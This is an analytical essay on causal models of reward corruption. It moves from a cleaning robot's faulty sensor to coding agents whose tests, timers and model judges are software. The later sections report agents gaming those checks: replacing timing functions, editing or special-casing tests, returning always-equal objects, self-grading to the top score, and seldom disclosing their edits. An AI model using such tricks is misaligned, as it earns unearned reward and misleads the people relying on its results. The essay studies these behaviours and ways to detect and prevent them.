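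A variable may also have too few values. A storeroom sensor stuck at its lowest reading would be just as broken as one stuck at its highest, but it would not give the robot an undeserved reward. If the model covers only the reward, two values are enough, since the modeller can define S as whether the sensor is stuck at its highest reading. If the model also includes an alarm that goes off for any fault, S needs a third value.

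A causal model can't contain both a variable for whether the robot broke the sensor and a variable for whether the sensor is broken, because the two are logically related. No intervention could make it true that the robot broke the sensor and false that the sensor is broken. A single variable with the values "working", "broken by the robot" and "broken by something else" would avoid the contradiction. However, Halpern says a similar variable for a shattered bottle "borders on cheating", because the modeller has to know the cause before assigning a value.

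If a variable presupposes a fact, that fact can't be a cause in the model. Halpern and Hitchcock consider a man who dies just before his 80th birthday. A variable for whether he dies then or lives on presupposes that he was born, so his birth can't be a cause of his death in that model. Similarly, a variable for whether the storeroom sensor works or is stuck presupposes that there is a sensor, so its installation is not a cause of the corrupt reward unless the modeller adds the possibility that the storeroom has no sensor.

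These guidelines help a modeller define a variable for the storeroom fault, but they don't determine whether the model should have one.

### Adding more variables

Halpern and Hitchcock say that a lawyer could reasonably object to a model if its verdict kept alternating as variables were added. If the verdict stopped changing after a certain point, that would be a good reason to accept the model at that point. In 2011, they left the question of when this happens to future research.

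Suppose a leaking roof ruined the sensor a minute before the robot reached the puddle, which would also have ruined it. If the modeller treats the leak as exogenous, the sensor is broken in this context whatever the robot does, so driving through the puddle does not count as a cause of the corrupt reward.

The modeller then adds a variable L for the leak, with S = max(L, W). This has the same form as the case where the robot cracked the worn-out sensor, so the drive is now a cause under the 2005 version and part of a cause under the 2015 version.

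Finally, the modeller adds a variable R, which is 1 if the water from the puddle reaches a sensor that still works. The equations become

R = min(W, 1 − L) and S = max(L, R).

The actual value of R is 0 because the leak came first. The drive is no longer a cause under either version. So as the model grows, the drive goes from not being a cause under the 2005 version to being one, and then back to not being one.

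The last model is the best of these because it is the only one that represents the order of events. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that anyone arguing that one event rather than another was the cause needs a variable whose value depends on which event was the cause. In a murder trial, that variable might be the side on which the bullet entered. For the sensor, it could be whether the log shows a failure before the robot reached the puddle.

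Each of these models is a conservative extension of the one before, meaning that however we set some of the old variables, the others respond as they did in the smaller model. Halpern proved that even under this restriction, the answer to whether one event caused another can alternate forever. Suppose the robot is humming while its reward is corrupt, and the two are unrelated. We add a variable X for an obscure circuit, whose actual value is 1. If X were 0 and the robot were silent, the reward would be correct. Under the 2005 version of the definition, the humming is now a cause of the corrupt reward, with that setting as its witness.

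Next we add a circuit Y that copies X. The reward is now correct if X and Y are both 0 and the robot is silent, or if they differ and the robot is humming. Clause (b) lets us keep the humming, set X to 0 and return Y to its actual value of 1. X and Y then differ, so the reward is correct, clause (b) fails, and the humming no longer counts as a cause. Another pair of circuits would repeat the cycle. The 2015 version doesn't allow this particular trick, because it keeps X at its actual value.

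A suitable normality ordering also stops the alternation. Halpern requires that any world where a new variable departs from its equation is not at least as normal as the actual world. A world where X is 0 can then no longer be a witness. He proved that under this condition, a single event that is not a cause does not become one in any conservative extension. An event that is a cause may stop being one, but it can't become one again.

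Halpern calls this a strong assumption, because it treats whatever actually happened to the new variables as normal. He thinks it is often reasonable in practice, since the variables we don't mention typically have their expected values, which is why we don't notice them. But it fails for the leaking roof. A dry roof is more normal than a leaking one, so adding L could turn the drive into a cause.

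The assumption also fails for any broken sensor whose default state is intact. A modeller can therefore leave out sensors that were working normally without ruling out anyone who would count as a cause in a larger model. Leaving out the broken sensor could rule out such a person, which is a good reason to include it.

### Ranking contexts

If the sensor is exogenous, an intact default does not favour either the actual world or the witness, even if the ordering ranks contexts too. Halpern and Hitchcock briefly mention "large worlds", which assign values to both exogenous and endogenous variables. Suppose a modeller ranks large worlds and counts the stuck storeroom sensor as abnormal. The definition changes only endogenous variables, so the sensor is stuck both in the actual world and in the witness for the robot's entry, and the two worlds are abnormal in the same respect.

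Large worlds could still be useful when a norm depends on the context. Suppose the robot is supposed to clean the storeroom at night and stay out during the day, and the time of day is exogenous. If worlds are written as (S, E, K), then (1, 0, 0) should be more normal than (1, 1, 1) by day and less normal at night. A single ordering of the endogenous values can't represent both norms. The modeller would need large worlds, a separate ordering for each context, or an endogenous variable for the time of day.

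Halpern has since proposed ranking contexts instead of worlds. However, as long as only endogenous variables can be causes, an exogenous fault cannot be tested as a cause under any ranking.

Halpern and Pass make a more radical change by letting the context itself vary. Their generalised definition allows backtracking, which means reasoning from a change in an event to a change in what led up to it. In their example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it before Billy's arrives. If we assume Billy would have refrained only in a situation where Suzy refrained too, Billy's throw becomes a cause of the broken bottle.

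The same reasoning could mislead an investigator in the storeroom. Suppose a power surge jammed the sensor and switched on a warning light. With backtracking, if the light had been off, there would have been no surge and the sensor would have worked, so the light counts as a cause of the corrupt reward. Halpern and Pass can exclude such results by holding the context fixed, but then the surge is part of the background again.

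Contexts also matter for blame. Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as its expected degree of responsibility, given the situations it considered possible before it acted. Suppose the robot's software estimated a 10% chance that the storeroom sensor was stuck. The robot's entry has degree of responsibility 1 for a corrupt reward if the sensor is stuck and 0 if it works, so its degree of blame is

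0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1.

An investigator might instead ask what the estimate should have been. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 given what the doctor believed, but high given what the doctor should have known. If the office had sent the robot a notice about the stuck sensor, the estimate should have been close to 1, and the degree of blame would also be close to 1. An exogenous fault can therefore affect the robot's degree of blame even though the fault has no share of the responsibility.

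### States that somebody could have influenced

A simple proposal is that any state should be endogenous if one of the parties could have influenced it. This works well for both stories, since the robot could have kept its sensor dry and the repair company could have fixed the one in the storeroom. It also fits the oxygen examples, since technicians can control oxygen in a laboratory chamber but nobody can control it in a forest.

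The proposal does not settle whether states that nobody could have influenced should be endogenous or exogenous. Suppose lightning jammed the storeroom sensor seconds before the robot entered. If the modeller treats the fault as exogenous, the robot's entry is again the only possible cause. Yet lightning is endogenous in the standard model of the forest fire, where it seems natural to call it a cause. The proposal is therefore more plausible as a minimum requirement than as a complete test.

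It also brings in many states that seem irrelevant. The manager could have locked the storeroom, switched off the robot's charger or cancelled the cleaning that night, and any of these would have prevented the corrupt reward. Norms can exclude most of them, just as they exclude neighbours who had no duty to water the flowers, but they don't reduce the computation. Chockler and Halpern cite a proof by Eiter and Lukasiewicz that testing for causes under an early version of the definition is NP-complete even if every variable has only two values, so no known method is fast for every large model.

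The word "parties" is also a problem. If only an outside contractor could have repaired the sensor, the proposal would not require the fault to be endogenous until somebody made a claim against the contractor. It would be better to include any state that anyone could have influenced, whether or not they are involved in the dispute. People may still disagree about whether the contractor could have arrived in time, but an investigator can look for evidence on that causal question.

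### Are the verdicts arbitrary?

Halpern regards the dependence of causal verdicts on a model as an advantage, though critics may call any verdict arbitrary if correct models of the same storeroom can imply different causes. He thinks this dependence leads people to argue about the right question, which is whose model better represents the aspects of the world that matter. Informal and legal arguments are often about this anyway. The repair company and the office manager could agree on every equation and disagree only about whether the fault belongs in the background.

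The philosopher Ned Hall thinks a bad result is still bad when causation is relative to a model. Halpern illustrates Hall's objection with a survey of two voters. Alice asks Betty which party she prefers, David asks Edward, and a clerk records both answers. David's report is obviously not a cause of what the clerk records for Betty. But suppose we replace the variable for Alice's report with one for whether the two reports agree. We can then calculate what the clerk records for Betty from this new variable and David's report, so David's report becomes a cause of that record. Hall calls this "plainly silly", even if the claim is only relative to the new model.

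Halpern agrees that the result is silly if Alice spoke to Betty. But if nobody spoke to Betty, and the clerk learned from a friend only that Betty and Edward have the same preference, the clerk would need David's report to work out Betty's answer. It would then be reasonable to call that report a cause. Which model is right is a matter of fact, since it depends on how the information reached the clerk. The puddle model with an exogenous fault was similarly wrong because it left out how the water affected the reward.

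This reply helps less with the storeroom, where several models describe the mechanism correctly. Fischer's point about disagreements is a reason to prefer treating the fault as endogenous there, since both sides can then share a model and differ only in the default they give the sensor.

Halpern makes a similar point about an election that a Republican wins easily. Jack, who normally votes Republican, and Jill, who normally votes Democrat, both stay home. If their preferences are exogenous, Jill's abstention is a cause of the victory and Jack's is not. Halpern calls this "somewhat draconian" because it leaves no room for weaker and stronger preferences. He would rather keep the preferences endogenous and treat a vote for the Democrat as highly abnormal for Jack. If normality ranks causes without excluding any, Jack's abstention is still a cause, but a much weaker one than Jill's.

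An endogenous fault leaves the modeller free to choose its default. Halpern and Hitchcock acknowledge that a modeller could defeat any causal claim by ranking the actual world as more normal than every witness. The law offers some guidance on which norms a modeller could defend. A seat belt that breaks in a crash could count as a cause of the passenger's death if it was weaker than the legal standard. If it met the standard and broke under extreme forces, we would blame the circumstances of the accident instead. A service contract could provide a similar standard for the storeroom sensor. If there is no contract and nobody was ever responsible for the sensor, two careful investigators might reasonably choose different defaults and reach different verdicts.

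## Sensors made of software

A language-model agent is a language model that works through tools, for example by editing files and running commands. Developers train and test many of these agents on programming tasks, where the reward comes from sensors that are themselves software. A test suite runs the agent's program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with expected values. A timer measures how fast the program runs. A scoring script combines such results into a number, and a model judge is a language model that grades the work.

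Suppose the office asks a coding agent to write the cleaning robot's reward program. Under the specification, a floor that scores 90 or more earns 1 and any other floor earns 0. The agent gets a reward of 1 if its program passes all five tests in a test suite. The test suite is intact if correct programs pass and incorrect ones fail, except for programs whose mistakes nobody would expect five tests to catch.

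### Drift without wear

| Sensor | Intact state | Who fixes it | Closest thing to drift | Recalibration | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite | Passes correct programs and fails incorrect ones | Authors of the specification and tests | The specification changes and the tests don't | Correcting an expected value | A new set of tests |
| Timer | Reports the running time of the code the task is about | Designers of the task | Other programs slow the machine down | Timing a reference program again | A different clock or machine |
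| Scoring script | Applies the agreed formula to genuine results | Designers of the task | The format of the results changes and the script doesn't | Changing a weight or threshold | A rewritten script |
| Model judge | Grades as the rubric requires, within a tolerance | Whoever writes the rubric and picks the model | The vendor updates the model | Rewording the rubric after a comparison with human grades | A different model |

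JCGM's definition of drift requires a change in the instrument's own measuring properties, and only the judge clearly meets it. If the office raises the threshold to 92 and forgets to update the tests, the tests haven't changed but no longer match the task. A busy machine affects a timer from outside, much as the heat of the robot's motor affects the dirt sensor. A vendor's update changes the judge itself, and its users may not notice. Ozer and Nti (2026) point out in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* that vendors update models without warning. In their own study, they fixed the exact identifier of each model and recorded the date of every call.

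### Altered timers and protected graders

An agent can also change a software sensor on purpose. In 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 and other leading models were cheating on its research-engineering tasks. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) mentions that one method was to replace the function that supplied the time, which misled the scoring software. As with tape over the lens, the reading no longer depended on how fast the program ran.

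Telling a model what the designers want may not prevent this. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces some of METR's figures. It reports that the rate of reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the intended task, was 80% with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked for only methods that the task's designer likely intended.

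Newer benchmarks therefore keep the sensor out of the agent's reach. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), the grading program builds its own timer and checks that the function it times is the one the finished software calls. Without this check, an agent could leave the timer alone but have it time a fast function that the software never uses. Like the photograph under the dirt sensor, this would break the mapping without touching the device.

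*OWE-Bench* (2026) tested fourteen models on long engineering tasks and found attempts to exploit the grading or the task in 38 of 2,912 trials, or 1.3%. Tampering with the grader never raised a score, because the grader used its own clean copy of the code. In its rubric for reward hacking, *FrogNano* (2026) classes a behaviour as "present" if the agent did it and "effective" if it could plausibly have changed the reward. It describes the second label as a judgement of possibility, not a causal estimate. If an agent edits a test and the grader discards the edit, the agent attempted to tamper, but the edit did not cause the reward.

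A protected sensor can still be inaccurate. In one task from *OWE-Bench*, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was supposed to speed up an interpreter, the software that runs programs in a given language. It sped up the practice programs instead and measured its progress only on them. The practice times were real, but they were poor evidence of the interpreter's speed. Across the benchmark's software tasks, one attempt in seven passed every check available during development and then scored zero on the hidden ones.

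### Whether a program can malfunction

A dirt sensor can work worse than others of the same model, so the others provide a standard for judging whether it functions properly. Copies of a program don't differ in this way. *On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2015) argues that, strictly speaking, software cannot malfunction.

They distinguish two kinds of malfunction. An artefact dysfunctions if it performs its function less reliably or effectively than one can justifiably expect from its type, as a car's starter motor does when it has a few missing teeth. An artefact misfunctions if it does its job but has an avoidable, undesirable side effect, like a camera that takes good pictures but overheats.

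Suppose a programmer wants to multiply x by y but writes a program that adds them. Every copy adds, so no copy is less reliable than the rest. Floridi and colleagues would judge each copy against addition, which it performs perfectly, and would blame the designer for the mistake. If a copy fails because of a damaged memory chip, the fault is in the hardware. Fresco and Primiero's earlier paper, *Miscomputation*, similarly distinguished errors of design from failures of operation.

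Side effects lead to the same conclusion. In 2008, a patch for the game EVE Online included a file with the same name as one the operating system needed to start, and thousands of computers would no longer start. Every copy of the patch had this fault, so there was no normal copy to compare it with. Floridi and colleagues allow that a whole program can misfunction in a loose sense if another program that met the same general requirements would not have the side effect, but they still trace the fault to the design or the specification.

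Suppose one of the office's five tests wrongly expects a floor with a score of exactly 90 to earn 0. On this view the test is not malfunctioning, because it does what its author wrote. The view also seems to imply that an agent can't make the test malfunction by editing it, because the edited file is a different program that does what its new text specifies. Both versions would therefore satisfy a norm that requires only that a program run as written.

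The office needs a norm for the file's role instead. The norm could require the file to be the authorised version, which a computer can check by comparing a short fingerprint of the contents before and after the agent's work. Or it could require the tests to agree with the specification. The faulty test meets the first norm but fails the second.

de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, reject the argument that every software failure without a hardware fault is a design error. They say it assumes that software is self-contained and that its engineers completely control what the machine does. Modern software is too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably, and many other people and processes help to build and run it. Its performance can therefore vary, often for the worse, without a hardware failure or a design error. De Haas and Houkes add that there is often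 no single clear answer to what failed or who could have foreseen it.

The original argument works well for a short test file, less well for a timer on a shared machine, and least well for a model judge that runs on a vendor's servers, where the same request may reach a different version next month. Such a judge can get worse, so a norm based on its earlier performance can reveal a decline. For the test file, "working as designed" excludes very little, and a modeller who uses it as the default will often face the problem of a sensor that faithfully follows a flawed design.

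### Tests that contradict the task

Zhong and colleagues deliberately built this problem into a benchmark. They took programming tasks from LiveCodeBench, which has short algorithmic problems, and SWE-bench, which has realistic repairs to software with many files. They then had a language model change the tests so that they contradicted the written task. In the "one-off" version, one expected value is wrong. In the "conflicting" version, a test with the right value remains alongside one with a wrong value. The office's faulty test is an example of the one-off version. Adding a second test that expected the same floor to earn 1 would make it an example of the conflicting version.

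No program that follows the specification can pass, so the pass rate measures how often a model cheats. For SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues confirmed that the changed tests failed both with the original correct solution and with no solution at all. They removed the 8.8% of one-off changes and 3.4% of conflicting changes that did not meet this condition. LiveCodeBench has no standard solutions, so they could not check its tasks this way.

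The agents could read and edit the tests, though their instructions prohibited editing them. GPT-5, a leading model in 2025, passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks.

These tests are exactly as their makers intended. They measure cheating accurately, since a pass shows that the agent broke a rule, but they do not accurately measure whether a program does what the task says. Whether the sensor is intact therefore depends on what it is used for. The same was true of the dirt sensor that read high but was good enough for comparing one night with the next.

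A causal model shows what follows for the office. Let T be 1 if a test contradicts the specification, and let G be 1 if the agent's program gives the answer in that test instead of the specified one. Let U be 1 if the agent gets a reward it doesn't deserve. Assume the program is otherwise correct. Then

U = min(T, G).

In a causal model without norms, the faulty test and the agent's program are both causes of the undeserved reward. They are both still causes if the specification sets the norm for each. If the makers' intention sets the norm for the test instead, a world with a corrected test is less normal than the actual one, so only the agent's program is a cause. If, in addition, the agent's job is to pass every test regardless of the specification, neither is a cause.

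The result changes if the question is why the reward was wrong, whether too high or too low. When the test is faulty, an agent that follows the specification gets 0 for a correct program, and an agent that fits its program to the test gets 1 for an incorrect one. The reward is wrong either way, so the equation is Error = T. The test alone causes the error, and the agent's choice determines only its direction.

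### Changing the test or satisfying it

Zhong and colleagues found four methods of cheating that affect the sensor differently. Some models changed the tests. Others recognised the test's input and returned the expected value only for that input, which leaves the sensor unchanged. The third method was to return an object that counts as equal to whatever the test compares it with. The test file stays the same, but the comparison always succeeds, so this is another case like the photograph. The fourth was to count how often the test called the program and return different outputs for the same input. Each comparison still works, but the test no longer shows how the program behaves in ordinary use.

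On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder changed the tests in more than 79% of their cheating runs. GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four cheating methods more than 14% of the time. Making the tests read-only prevented the models from changing them but did not prevent the other three methods. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but the models also did worse on the original tasks.

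Editing the test file does not always make the reward wrong. Suppose the agent corrects the office's faulty test and submits a correct program. The agent deserves its reward, even though it has tampered with the sensor. The next table compares two defaults for the test file.

| What the agent does | Default is the file as its makers wrote it | Default is agreement with the specification |
|---|---|---|
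| Fits its program to the faulty test | Intact | Corrupt since before the agent started |
| Corrects the faulty test | Altered by the agent | Intact again |
| Makes a correct test wrong | Altered by the agent | Corrupted by the agent |
| Leaves the faulty test failing | Intact | Corrupt since before the agent started |

Using the makers' version of the test file as the default works well for detecting edits, but it doesn't distinguish helpful edits from harmful ones. Under this default, satisfying a faulty test isn't reward corruption, because the file hasn't changed. If the default is instead a test that agrees with the specification, the faulty test does count as corruption, but whoever wrote the test introduced it and the agent exploited it. The agent's program is not a fault in the sensor under either default, so an objection to that program has to rest on a norm for the agent, such as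 the instruction to follow the specification.

Helpful edits are common. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave eight models nine programming problems with accidentally faulty tests, most of which rejected valid answers that differed from a stored one. Across four versions of the experiment, agents edited the test files in 95 runs. The submitted solution was correct in 70 of these runs, and in 10 a wrong solution passed because of the edit. In the other 15, either a wrong solution still failed or the audit was inconclusive. Gomez counted all 95 as reward hacking because the rules prohibited editing the tests, whatever the result. Agents mentioned the edit in their submitted answer in only three runs.

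Some agents could also report a faulty test to a human reviewer. Reward hacking, including hard-coded answers, fell from 23.6% of runs to 5.3% when agents had both this option and a written policy against hacking. The reporting option alone reduced it to 15.0%, and the policy alone to 9.7%. The experiment used only nine problems, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain. The instructions also said that reporting was better than gaming the tests. Still, the result supports giving an agent a permitted way to question its sensor, as when the robot reports a high reading to the technician.

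Gomez had to recalibrate the tests to find out which solutions were correct. Claude Fable 5 worked out the right rule for each problem from the problem statement alone. It was also one of the models in the experiment, so a model from another company did the same independently. Their rules did not genuinely conflict in any of 424 disputed runs. The corrected rules raised the models' average success rate by 21 percentage points with no change to the solutions.

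Ozer and Nti separated the two kinds of cheating more directly. They wrote 20 small tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. Seven models attempted every task under six conditions, for 840 runs, and cheated in 467 of them. They edited the test file in 27 of those runs. In the other 440 they fitted their program to the faulty test, so checking only for altered files would have missed 94% of the cheating. Gemini 3.6 Flash fitted its program to the faulty test in all 120 of its runs, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated.

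The instructions told the agents to follow the specification, but also said that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. Ozer and Nti added a sentence saying that the specification takes priority and that the agent should leave a contradictory test failing and explain why. No agent cheated in the 280 runs that followed. The added sentence made clear which of the two norms applied, and most of the models had previously chosen the other one. The tasks were very simple, though. The strictest instructions in ImpossibleBench, which told agents to stop if they found a flawed test, reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% on conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. On the more complicated SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 still cheated 54% of the time under similar instructions.

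### Model judges

A model judge learns how to grade from training rather than from a written list of expected values. The standard "as its makers wrote it" is therefore of little use for deciding when such a judge is intact, and the norm has to come from the purpose of the grades.

OpenAI trained a model with a judge that scored answers mentioning goblins and similar creatures higher than comparable answers without them. According to MIRI, the model learned to mention creatures, OpenAI trained further models on its answers, and several of those models mentioned them excessively. The judge worked as its training had left it, and nobody had tampered with it. It was faulty only relative to what OpenAI wanted it to reward.

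A model that grades its own work is an extreme case. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* includes a short proof that such a model does best by always giving itself the top grade. Suppose the top grade earns 1 and is always available, honest work earns at most r at each step, where r is less than 1, and γ is the discount on each further step. Always taking the top grade is worth

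1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

Working honestly for one step and then maximizing reward is worth at most r + γ/(1 − γ). Receiving the top grade at every step is therefore worth at least 1 − r more.

In the experiment, researchers trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do arithmetic and summarise news articles. In one condition, the model's grade for its own answer was its reward. In a second, the model still graded itself, but its reward came from an outside measure. A third had no self-grading. When Llama's grades set its reward for summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. Without self-grading, accuracy was about 0.20.

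On summaries, the average grade exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when it set the reward and by about 0.55 when it didn't. Some of the 0.55 may come from the measure of accuracy, which counts words shared with a reference summary and can give a good summary a low score. The comparison between the two conditions is more informative, because they differed only in whether the grade set the reward. The sensor's error is about 0.37 if the norm is how the model grades when the grade doesn't set the reward, and about 0.92 if the norm is accuracy. The sensor also drifts in the strict sense, because every training step that changes the agent also changes the judge.

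Separate judges also need calibration, usually against people. Ozer and Nti used two judges to find excuses in models' answers, and a doctoral student independently coded 141 of the answers. The student's agreement with the judges was 0.81 and 0.82, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For a later analysis of how agents concealed their cheating, one judge's service blocked most of the requests, so Ozer and Nti replaced it with a model from another company. The new judge and the remaining one agreed well, but nobody compared their grades in that analysis with a person's, so the two could have shared a mistake.

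Developers also use judges to check other sensors. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training process in which a judge inspected solutions that had passed their tests, and those it classed as successful hacks received no reward. Other judges looked for nearly identical solutions that had received different grades. If every attempt at a task failed, they checked whether the task was hard, its requirements were unclear, its software environment was broken or the grading was wrong. They also checked whether hidden tests relied on assumptions that the task never stated, which a comparison with the authorised test file would not reveal.
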